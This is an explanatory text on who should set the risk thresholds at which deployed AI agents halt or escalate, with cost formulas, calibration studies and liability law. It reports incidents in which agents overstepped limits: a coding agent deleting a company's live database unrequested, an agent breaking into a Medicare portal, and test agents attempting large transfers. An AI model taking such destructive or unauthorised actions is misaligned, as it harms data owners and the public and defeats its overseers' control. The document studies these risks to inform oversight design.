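# Who should set the risk thresholds at which deployed AI agents must stop

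## What a stop threshold is and who can set one

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions through other software or machines. It may pay an invoice, change a program's code or adjust the dose on an infusion pump, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions about these tasks. An agent is deployed once an organisation relies on it for real work. A stop threshold is the level of estimated risk at which a deployed agent must halt or pass the decision to someone else. Firms often define the threshold using a proxy that is easier to measure than risk, such as the size of a payment.

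Somebody has to choose that level, and more and more organisations face the choice. Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies plan to deploy agents within two years, while only one in five has a mature way of governing them. Companies may not carry out their plans, and "mature" is a vague term, so the figures show the direction of the trend more than its size.

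The running example in the chapters below is an agent that pays supplier invoices for a mid-sized firm. It reads each invoice as it arrives, matches it to an order and sends the money from the firm's bank account.

### Where an agent can be halted

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instruction and any available information, then proposes a command for another piece of software. A surrounding program runs the command and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. One payment by the invoice agent might take a dozen such turns, including opening the email, reading the attachment, looking up the order, comparing the amounts, fetching the supplier's bank details, filling in the transfer and sending it. Agents can do all this without direct human intervention, as Computer Weekly notes of payments and customer databases, so nobody sees the intermediate steps unless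 something interrupts the loop.

The interruption can come from four places, one of which is the model's training. The developer (the company that builds the model or the agent product) can train the model to refuse certain tasks or to ask before attempting them. Training makes this behaviour likely but not certain.

A separate program can also check each command before the agent runs it, and either let it through or hold it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe one such check in a report on agents that accompanies the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. In LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a configurable policy selects which commands to hold until a decision is made to approve, edit or reject them.

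Permission settings work earlier and more crudely. The firm that uses the agent in its own operations (the "deployer" in EU law) decides which passwords and access keys the agent gets. An invoice agent with no key to the payroll system can't pay salaries, whatever it concludes.

Parties outside the firm can also set limits. A bank can refuse any transfer above a cap, and a hosting company can delay every deletion by two days. These limits apply whether a person, a script or an agent issued the command.

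A firm can rely on some of these places more than others. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. By that standard, a stop that exists only in the model's training is the weakest of the four, and a bank's cap is among the strongest.

### Measure, level, consequence

Every stop threshold has three parts: something to measure, a level, and a consequence when an action crosses that level. The consequence matters as much as the level, and it can take several forms. An agent can escalate, which means pausing and passing the decision to a person or another authorised checker. A hard block is a stop that the current user cannot override. A soft warning is a prompt that the user can dismiss before the action goes ahead. An agent can also switch to a fallback mode, a safe and reduced way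 of working. The examples below are invented but ordinary.

| Measure | Situation | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Software estimates the chance that a card payment is fraudulent | 5% | Escalation: bank staff phone the cardholder |
| Size of transaction | An agent orders office supplies | $500 | Hard block until a manager approves |
| Irreversibility | An agent is about to email someone outside the firm | Any message that the sender can't recall | Soft warning: the user clicks to confirm |
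| Loss of data | An agent tidies a shared drive | More than 100 deleted files | Fallback mode: the agent can read files but not delete them |

Only the card payment involves an actual estimate of risk. The other measures are stand-ins for risk, and they fail in predictable ways. A $40,000 rent payment to the same landlord every month carries very little risk, while a $900 payment to a payee whose bank account changed yesterday may be fraud. A threshold on single actions can also miss harm that builds up over several of them. For example, a $500 cap allows four payments of $450. In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, quoted by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI argued more generally that incidents may come "from the specific order and combination of tool calls" rather than from any single failure.

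Official guidance tends to name the measure without setting the level at which an agent must stop. In its January 2026 framework for agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked organisations to define the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. Bengio and colleagues list the framework's four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. Fintech News Singapore gives making payments as an example of an irreversible action under the framework. Read literally, the framework would have the invoice agent escalate every invoice, which would give the firm little reason to use the agent. A sensible firm will read it less literally, so someone at the firm must choose the figure above which the agent needs approval.

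### Missed stops and needless stops

A threshold can fail in two ways. A missed stop is a harmful action that went ahead because it fell below the threshold or the check failed. A needless stop halts an action that would have been harmless.

Suppose the firm receives 1,000 invoices a month, five of them forged, and that a clerk who looks at a forged invoice always spots it. With a cap of $10,000, the agent escalates 50 invoices, two of them forged, which makes 48 needless stops and three missed ones. If the firm lowers the cap to $2,000, the agent escalates 300 invoices, four of them forged, so missed stops fall to one and needless stops rise to 296. This trade-off is hard to avoid when forged and honest invoices overlap in size, because any cap low enough to catch the small forgeries also catches many small honest invoices. Whether catching two more forgeries justifies 248 more needless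 stops depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which the next chapter discusses.

A better measure can improve both figures at once. If the agent escalated only invoices whose bank details differ from those on the supplier's last invoice, it might stop 20 a month and still intercept four of the five forgeries. So people who disagree about where to set the level would sometimes do better to discuss what to measure.

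The example's least realistic assumption is that the clerk always spots a forgery. After the two-hundredth honest invoice, people start to click "approve" without reading. Bengio and colleagues report that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft wants agents to escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. IMDA tells organisations to audit regularly whether their human oversight still works. Past some point, a stricter threshold produces both more needless stops and more missed ones. It is uncertain where that point lies. Bengio and colleagues summarise Anthropic usage data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, which doesn't look like simple inattention.

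A missed stop may also go unnoticed for months, whereas a needless one annoys a clerk the same morning.

### The four candidate setters

Four kinds of organisation could plausibly choose the level, and each already controls part of the arrangement.

The developer controls the model's training, the product's default settings and the stopping mechanism. It sees how its agent behaves across many customers, though it knows little about any one customer's suppliers or patients. The deploying firm has that local knowledge. It grants the agent's permissions, sets the caps and employs the people who answer escalations. It also gains most directly when the agent finishes more work in a given time.

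Sector regulators are public authorities with power over one industry, such as banking supervisors or the agencies that approve medical devices. They can attach conditions to a licence and punish firms that violate them. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), write shared definitions, test methods and management procedures. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

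Bengio and colleagues recommend that developers build the means to pause, redirect and shut down an agent, and that deploying firms set the thresholds according to their "operational context and risk tolerance". This is expert advice, drawn largely from what companies and governments already recommend, and nobody has tested it against another division of responsibility. The same report also recommends that developers use performance data to determine when approval requirements can be relaxed, which gives them some say over the thresholds too. It doesn't specify whose risk tolerance should count when the harm falls on someone outside the firm.

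Public rules have so far dealt mostly with whether a system can be stopped. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, but it gives no figure for when they should. The Chinese standards committee TC260 calls for "circuit breakers" in highly autonomous operations and is drafting a basic safety specification for agents. For now, the threshold depends mostly on the developer's defaults and on whether the deploying firm changes them.

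### Two incidents of 2026

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jacobs gives PocketOS's side in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent tried to fix a mismatch in login credentials by deleting a storage volume that supposedly belonged to a test environment. The volume held the company's live data, and the deletion took nine seconds. Jacobs wrote that several months of records were gone for good, but the hosting company, Railway, later recovered the database, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

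The agent could have been stopped at any of the four places. In an explanation generated afterwards, the model listed rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. Such an explanation is poor evidence of why the model acted as it did, but nobody disputes that it ran the command. No check intervened, and Railway's programming interface ran the deletion without asking for confirmation. The permissions were far too wide, because the agent had found an access key on the user's machine that opened the customer's entire account. Railway offered narrower keys, but Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a key didn't make it obvious which one to pick, and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required. Railway's dashboard already had an outside limit, a 48-hour period in which people could undo a deletion, but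 the interface that agents use did not.

The developers, PocketOS and Railway each controlled part of the threshold, and nobody was responsible for all of it. The quickest fix came from Railway, which is not one of the four candidate setters. By 1 May, it had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the programming interface (Railway, 2026). This kind of threshold adds unusually little work, because legitimate deletions still go through without anyone's approval. It works for data that a company can keep for two more days, but it would not help with an instant bank transfer.

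The year's best-known case in Australia fits the question less well. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

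This agent was internal, not deployed by a customer, and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the access "during internal training and evaluation". The case therefore provides little evidence of how often deployed agents do such things, but it illustrates how an ordinary research task can turn into a break-in when nothing makes the agent halt at a refusal, and how long a missed stop can go unnoticed even by the company that built the agent.

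### Release thresholds are a separate matter

AI companies also use the word "threshold" for a level of dangerous capability in a model. Before releasing a model, they test, for instance, how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon, and a result above the capability threshold can delay the release or bring in extra safeguards. Companies apply a capability threshold to a model as a whole, based on the worst anyone could do with it, whereas a stop threshold applies to one action in one workplace, and the invoice agent may meet it hundreds of times a month. Research on capability thresholds has some bearing on how to divide a decision among several setters, but it cannot show where to set a payment cap, because an agent needs no dangerous capability to pay a forged invoice.

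Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about the companies that build the most advanced models. The International Bar Association's September article *Artificial intelligence* reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other companies' systems during tests, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the company would welcome safety requirements for such developers. A law setting those requirements could settle how developers test and release their models and still leave the invoice agent's cap where the firm's finance department set it.

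## Working out the risk level at which stopping pays

When the firm in the running example lowered its invoice cap from $10,000 to $2,000, it caught two more forgeries and made 248 more needless stops. The change was worth it if the extra stops cost less than the forgeries would have. Suppose each stop costs $5 in a clerk's time and delay. The 250 extra stops then cost $1,250, while the two forgeries, each for more than $2,000, would have cost over $4,000, so lowering the cap paid. Checking the remaining 700 invoices would not pay, because the firm would spend $3,500 to catch one forgery of less than $2,000.

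The same comparison, made for a single action, gives a general formula.

### The break-even formula

Let p be the probability that an action causes harm and L the loss if it does. Let c be the cost of a stop, meaning review and delay, and e the reviewer's catch rate, the share of harmful actions reaching the reviewer that the reviewer blocks. If the agent goes ahead, the expected loss is pL. If it stops, the firm pays c for certain and still suffers the harmful actions that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − e)L. Stopping is cheaper when

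c + p(1 − e)L < pL, which simplifies to **p > c/(eL)**.

With c = $5, L = $10,000 and e = 0.9, the threshold is 5/9,000, or about 0.056%, which is one harmful payment in 1,800. At that rate, 1,800 stops cost $9,000 and include one harmful payment on average. The reviewer blocks nine in ten harmful payments, so the stops also save $9,000 on average. An agent that accurately estimates a 99.9% chance that an invoice is genuine should still stop, because the remaining 0.1% risk is above the threshold.

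The derivation assumes that the estimate of p is accurate, that one figure describes the loss, that the setter cares only about average costs, and that reviewers never reject a good action. The last assumption is the easiest to relax. If the clerk wrongly rejects 2% of genuine invoices, and each mistake costs $50 in late fees and apologies, every stop costs about $1 more and the threshold rises to about 0.067%. The adjustment would be much larger for an agent whose good actions lose their value when delayed.

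### When the setter bears only part of the loss

L is whatever loss the setter counts. If the firm bears only a quarter of the total loss, because the rest falls on suppliers, customers or an insurer, it counts $2,500. The risk level at which it prefers to stop then rises fourfold, to about 0.22%.

A payment with a 0.1% risk lies between the two levels. Stopping it costs $5 and prevents $9 of expected loss, but the firm would have borne only $2.25 of that loss. Even a firm that has accurate figures and means no harm therefore lets the payment through. Over 10,000 such payments, it saves $50,000 in reviews and allows $90,000 of preventable losses, of which $67,500 falls on other people.

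The choice of setter matters because the private and social thresholds differ. Better data or a better model would not close this gap, since the firm has judged its own interests correctly. A setter can also choose a threshold that is too low. A public authority that takes the blame for every forged payment, but loses nothing from delays, will count L in full and c hardly at all. If it counts a tenth of c, it will prefer a threshold of 0.0056%. The legal rules in the next chapter determine how much of the loss the firm bears.

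### What a weak reviewer does to the threshold

Stopping is less worthwhile when the reviewer misses most harmful actions. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of them, a rate taken from an experiment with human reviewers discussed in the chapter on developers, the break-even risk level rises to about 0.37%. Taken at face value, the result implies that the firm should stop fewer payments.

That conclusion assumes the review stays poor, but improving it is usually the cheapest change to make. For a payment with a risk of 0.5%, the weak reviewer's $5 check prevents $6.80 of expected loss, a net gain of $1.80. At the same $5 cost, a reviewer with a catch rate of 0.9 prevents $45, a net gain of $40. Even if the firm had to triple its spending per review to get that catch rate (c = $15, e = 0.9), it would still gain more than with the weak reviewer, and the threshold would be 0.17%, less than half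 the weak reviewer's. The firm should improve the review first and then recalculate the threshold.

Approval fatigue makes the catch rate depend on the threshold, so a firm that measures e at 50 stops a month can't assume the same figure at 500. Weak review also compounds the private gap. A firm that bears a quarter of the loss and whose reviewers have a catch rate of 0.136 would prefer a threshold of about 1.5%, roughly 26 times the original level.

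### Limits on the total

A larger company might have agents that make 10,000 payments a day, each with a risk just below 0.056%. The threshold stops none of them, and the company can expect about 5.6 harmful payments a day, costing about $56,000. Under the formula this loss is acceptable, because reviewing every payment would cost $50,000 and prevent about that much in losses. But a per-action threshold doesn't limit the total expected loss, which doubles if the company makes twice as many payments. The same error in the risk estimate can also affect many payments, for example when a fraudster learns what makes an invoice look safe and sends hundreds of them.

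The company therefore also needs a cumulative limit, such as a halt once the day's estimated losses reach a set sum. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a model for monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected size of the harm over a specified period and uses a risk budget to limit how much each component of the system may contribute.

Risk also builds up within one long task. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the risk at each step and T is the number of steps before a review. At 0.056% a step, a dozen steps carry a risk of about 0.66%, and 10,000 steps make at least one harmful action almost certain. The paper describes the growth as faster than proportional when h is small, but its formula gives growth slightly slower than proportional. Letting an agent run longer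 without review still raises the risk.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) works out a cumulative limit in detail. A program outside the model prices each risky action and deducts that price from a reserve. When the price exceeds what is left, the program substitutes something safer, such as a draft for a person to approve. Splitting a payment into four should not get around the limit, because all four parts draw on the same reserve. The boundary between small and large payments stays fixed whatever remains in the reserve, so a large reserve can't cause a large refund to be treated as a small one.

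Chen tried the scheme on database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline service tasks. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority varied 22-fold across these tasks, so a budget that suits one kind of work is a poor guide for another. In a live test with three models, a low budget prevented all losses, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because most risky actions are blocked under a low budget anyway.

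### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

The idea behind the formula comes from pattern recognition, in which a program sorts inputs into classes. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for declining to classify an uncertain input. The program should abstain when the expected loss from predicting exceeds the cost of rejecting, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains. If the reviewer catches everything (e = 1), the formula above becomes Chow's rule: stop when p > c/L.

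*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a case where the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining to answer. The program should answer only when its confidence is above 80%, and whether that confidence is 88% or 96% makes no difference. Likewise, whoever sets an agent's risk threshold needs to know only whether an action's risk is above or below it, which is easier than knowing the exact risk.

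Two lines of research grew from this. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough, and researchers measure how its error rate falls as it answers less often. In learning to defer, developers train a model to hand certain cases to a human expert. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an agent that prepares sales quotes and uses a simpler version without this training. The agent's confidence thresholds are set to reach a target error rate, and a person is the last stage.

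In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) restated the cost rule for language-model agents, which should escalate when their confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of escalation cost to error cost. They treat the human's decision as correct by definition, so their rule has no catch rate. They also proved that a systematic bias in the agent's confidence, in either direction, raises the expected cost. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* similarly reported that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the probabilities contain errors. How well the formula works therefore depends on how accurate the estimate of p is.

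### Whether agents can estimate their own risk

An agent's confidence can be wrong in two ways, which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results, so tasks rated at 80% should succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures. A firm with good records can correct poor calibration by replacing a stated 90% with the past success rate of tasks rated at 90%. But if the agent rates every task at 90%, this correction can't show which tasks are more likely to fail.

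Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found both problems in coding agents. They had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked the same models to review the results and estimate the chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% on average and succeeded on 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs narrowed the gap. For the GPT model, a statistical correction almost removed it, cutting the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But the model's discrimination score was only 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so its corrected estimates closely matched the average success rate but hardly distinguished good work from bad.

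Other tests found overconfidence too. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on command-line tasks. On one benchmark, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and 38 for the worst. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, and that the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through a task.

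Researchers disagree about whether models act sensibly on the estimates they have. Barkan and colleagues offered models contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the models chose roughly rationally given their inflated confidence. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty for a wrong answer to as much as 100 times the reward for a right one. At that level a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure, yet the models still answered almost everything. The difference in stakes may explain the different results. If so, the invoice agent may also fail to stop when it should, because its stakes are far more lopsided than a one-dollar bet.

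Writing the threshold into the agent's instructions is therefore unreliable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%, but raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, abstained more when its confidence was low and when the instructed threshold was high. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also improved a small model's decisions by training it to compare the costs explicitly in its reasoning. It then made almost every decision correctly when the prompt supplied the probability of being right, and about 84% correctly when the prompt did not.

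A program outside the model can apply the threshold instead. When Wang and colleagues did this with the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on a very hard exam, but still below the zero a model would get by refusing every question. Moon found that an outside threshold tuned on one set of questions could do worse on another set than giving the model the option to abstain. A firm that recalibrates its agent on domestic invoices shouldn't assume that the correction holds for foreign ones.

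Better training may improve the estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent when its confidence matched a task's final outcome, and its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned which tasks it tended to fail, but was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Newer models are not reliably better. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared 20 models on questions where some errors were more serious than others. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, against 61% for the older GPT-5, but scored slightly lower once the seriousness of errors was counted, because it answered more questions it should have refused.

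None of these experiments tests what the invoice rule requires. They measure failure at a task, which is often harmless, and they involve probabilities of 20% or 80%, whereas the invoice agent would have to distinguish a risk of 0.03% from one of 0.1%. For now a firm will do better to estimate p for each group of invoices from its own records, without using the agent's confidence. In the running example, 20 invoices a month arrive with changed bank details and four of them are forged, a risk of 20%. The other 980 include one forgery, a risk of about 0.1%. If a forgery costs the amount of the invoice, the formula justifies stopping invoices worth more than about $28 in the first group and more than about $5,400 in the second. However, five forgeries are too few to estimate either risk precisely, and forgers will change their methods once they notice the check.

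### Rare disasters, irreversible actions and harms without a price

An average loss of $10,000 can hide rare losses that are far larger. Suppose 999 harmful payments in 1,000 cost $1,000 each and the last costs $9 million. The average is almost exactly $10,000, but a firm that has seen only a few dozen incidents probably won't have seen a $9 million loss. It will then estimate L at $1,000 and set its threshold ten times too high. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern, in which most failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, as common among agents. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score and treat them as hard constraints, because an average would hide the risk from an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

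Irreversible actions raise L, because nobody can reduce the damage afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from those that only read data to those that nobody can undo. Their system puts any action it doesn't recognise in the last class. Sending information to outsiders also belongs there, because recipients may read a message before anyone deletes it. In recorded runs, the system would have asked for approval before all 29 attack actions that the study could identify, against 18 for a simple rule that asked before any change to data. In harmless runs, it added only nine requests to about 1,900. The whole improvement came from treating web access as a possible leak once the agent had read data. The classes are also uncertain, since a co-author who reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI help agreed with 75. Waghmare and Sufi don't offer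 reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action may do serious harm before anyone can compensate for it.

Agents do not seem to add this extra caution on their own. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of cases and held back correctly in only 59%. They were no better at holding back when the task would change something than when it only asked for a report. Some cancelled a flight before checking that they could book another. Three attempted a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

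Some harms have no agreed price. A wrong dose can kill a patient, and published medical records stay public. If L is treated as infinite, the threshold falls to zero and the agent must stop before every action with the slightest risk. A fixed prohibition avoids this by ruling out a kind of action instead of setting a probability. For example, the invoice agent could be forbidden to change a supplier's bank details, however sure it is. Chen similarly argues that commitments to third parties, which no budget can reverse, should go to a person by default.

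The main advantage of a prohibition is that it doesn't depend on an estimate of p, which may be wrong or which someone may have a reason to skew. Its drawback is that it ignores the harm caused by not acting. An infusion pump that may never raise a dose without a nurse will leave some patients in pain on a busy night. Prohibitions therefore make most sense where a person can easily do the forbidden thing instead. For example, a clerk can phone the 20 suppliers a month whose bank details have changed. For the pump, a ban on doses above a set maximum is easier to defend than a ban on every increase.

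### Testing a published number: the 0.70 cut-offs

Someone setting a threshold may prefer to borrow a number, and should then ask where it came from. One source is *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, July 2026), from the research lab of the bank Santander. Its protocol is for deciding whether a company should automate a whole job role. It first checks that automation would save money, then scores the role from 0 to 1 on four risks: lost know-how, lower resilience, regulatory exposure and damaged trust. A person stays involved if any score is 0.70 or more, or if the weighted average is 0.60 or more. The limit on the average is meant to catch roles with several moderate risks.

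Rodríguez Arias and colleagues say that the lab's staff agreed on these values among themselves and did not fit them to outcomes. They give three grounds for 0.70. The first is that it matches the point at which automation would conflict with existing or imminent regulation. The second is that companies have historically been unable to repair the damage above that level, for which they cite two books on organisational knowledge but no data. The third is that the results are robust, because raising the cut-off by 14% would not change the outcome for any of four example roles.

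The robustness test shows that the four examples are clear cases, but it gives no reason to prefer a cut-off of 0.70. The roles are stylised, and none of their scores falls between 0.32 and 0.80, so a cut-off of 0.40 would have produced the same four decisions. Using one cut-off for all four risks also needs justification, because the break-even level depends on the size of the loss and the cost of stopping, and these differ between a regulatory fine and the loss of an experienced engineer.

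The score would be useless as a stop threshold for an agent because it is a weighted sum of ratings, not a probability of harm. Invoice data entry, one of the four roles, scores 0.10, and the protocol approves it for automation but does not specify which invoices the agent should escalate. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues have begun comparing the protocol with past automation decisions but have no results yet.

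## Who pays when the threshold is wrong

A firm that bears a quarter of the losses its agent causes will prefer the agent to stop at a risk of 0.22%, although a threshold of 0.056% would be better for everyone taken together. Liability law can narrow this gap by making the firm pay for harm to outsiders. If the firm expects to pay for all of that harm, its preferred threshold falls to 0.056%. How far the threshold moves in practice depends on what victims can prove and on who ultimately pays under contracts and insurance.

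### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The US judge Learned Hand turned this into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner must take a precaution if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the loss (L), or B < PL.

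With the reviewer's catch rate e included, the test becomes c < peL, which is the break-even formula rearranged. With the earlier figures, a firm that lets through a payment with a 0.1% risk is negligent, because a $5 review would have prevented $9 of expected loss. At a risk of 0.03%, the review would have prevented only $2.70, so the firm is not negligent and the victim bears the loss. Courts seldom have such figures. They judge reasonable care from industry standards, research, official guidance and legal requirements, according to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents.

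Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It will still stop an action only when the review costs less than the harm it prevents, so the threshold is again 0.056%. Strict liability differs from negligence in who pays for harm from actions below the threshold. The larger company in the last chapter could expect losses of about $56,000 a day from payments just under that level. Under negligence it owes outsiders nothing, since no single payment was risky enough to require a stop. Under strict liability it owes the full amount, which gives it a reason to make fewer risky payments or find a better measure.

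All this assumes that courts can observe the threshold and that the firm can pay. If courts can't observe the threshold, a negligence rule loses more of its effect than strict liability does. Under negligence, victims must show that the firm was too lax, which takes logs, the risk estimate at the time and an expert to interpret them. If they manage this in one deserving case out of four, the firm expects to pay a quarter of the loss and will prefer a threshold of about 0.2%. Under strict liability, victims must prove the harm and its cause but not the firm's carelessness.

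Strict liability does worse than negligence when the firm is too poor to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an action carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a $9 million loss, and an $8 review would catch half of the harmful actions. The review prevents $45 of expected loss, so it is well worth buying. But a firm with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million. Under strict liability, its expected bill is $10 without the review and $5 with it, so it won't spend $8 to save $5. Under negligence, a firm that pays for the review has taken due care and owes nothing even when the reviewer misses something. The review saves it the whole $10, so it will pay the $8. With assets of $500,000, it would skip the review under either rule. A legislature that chooses strict liability for agents therefore has a good reason to make insurance compulsory too.

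### What the new European directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for damage caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither the new directive nor the old one. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* removed this gap. Agents on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules.

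Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and some are late. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Gives a patient an overdose | Yes, for injury or death |
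| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, because the data are private |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are professional |
| Pays a forged invoice from a firm's account | No, because the firm lost only money |

The directive therefore gives the maker of an infusion pump a strong reason to choose its threshold carefully, but it gives the maker of an invoice agent almost no reason to do so. PocketOS, the company whose database a coding agent deleted, could not have claimed compensation under the directive. Like the victims of an invoice agent's mistakes, it has to rely on contracts and national law.

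A deploying firm can also count as a manufacturer. The definition includes a company that sells an agent under its own name, builds one for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's product outside the maker's control. In general, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee. If a hospital adjusts a dose limit within the range the developer planned for, the developer would probably remain liable, but if it disables the limit, the hospital might become liable itself. Courts have not yet decided such a case.

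The directive makes proof easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant does not, the court presumes the product was defective. This duty covers only evidence the defendant has, so a developer that never logged its agent's risk estimates has none to disclose. But a court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows a defect is likely. In either case, the defendant may rebut the presumption.

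A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while the centre-right considered the AI Act sufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also considered it sufficient for risks from autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). But the Act relies on duties and fines, and fines don't compensate the person who lost money.

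### Blaming the agent

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, better known as AB 316, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the bill in October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its starting date as 1 January 2026.

The practical change is small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of the bill, that it knew of no defendant who had won with the defense that an AI acted on its own. Business groups feared that the bill would also exclude evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, but the final text expressly allows such evidence. The victim must still prove the case. A firm can no longer blame its invoice agent's autonomy for a payment, but it can still argue that nobody could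 have foreseen the payment or that the developer chose a bad default.

Air Canada made the best-known attempt to blame the machine. In 2022, its chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline then refused the discount. In the tribunal's paraphrase, it argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered questions. Still, a firm that is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers should presumably also be responsible for what its agent does to them.

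Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled on trades made by software in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a technical fault, trading programs on Quoine's currency platform had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades. The court held that the trades were valid contracts and that Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software. Both decisions make a firm answerable for its automated system but leave open how cautious the system has to be.

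### Moving the loss by contract

The company a victim sues may not be the one that finally pays. A developer can cap what it owes a customer, often at a year's fees, and can require the customer to cover claims from outsiders. If a developer charges $12,000 a year under such a cap and its agent causes a $200,000 loss, the developer pays at most 6% of the loss. Interface argues that deploying firms often bear an unfair share of losses because they have too little bargaining power, but it gives no figures.

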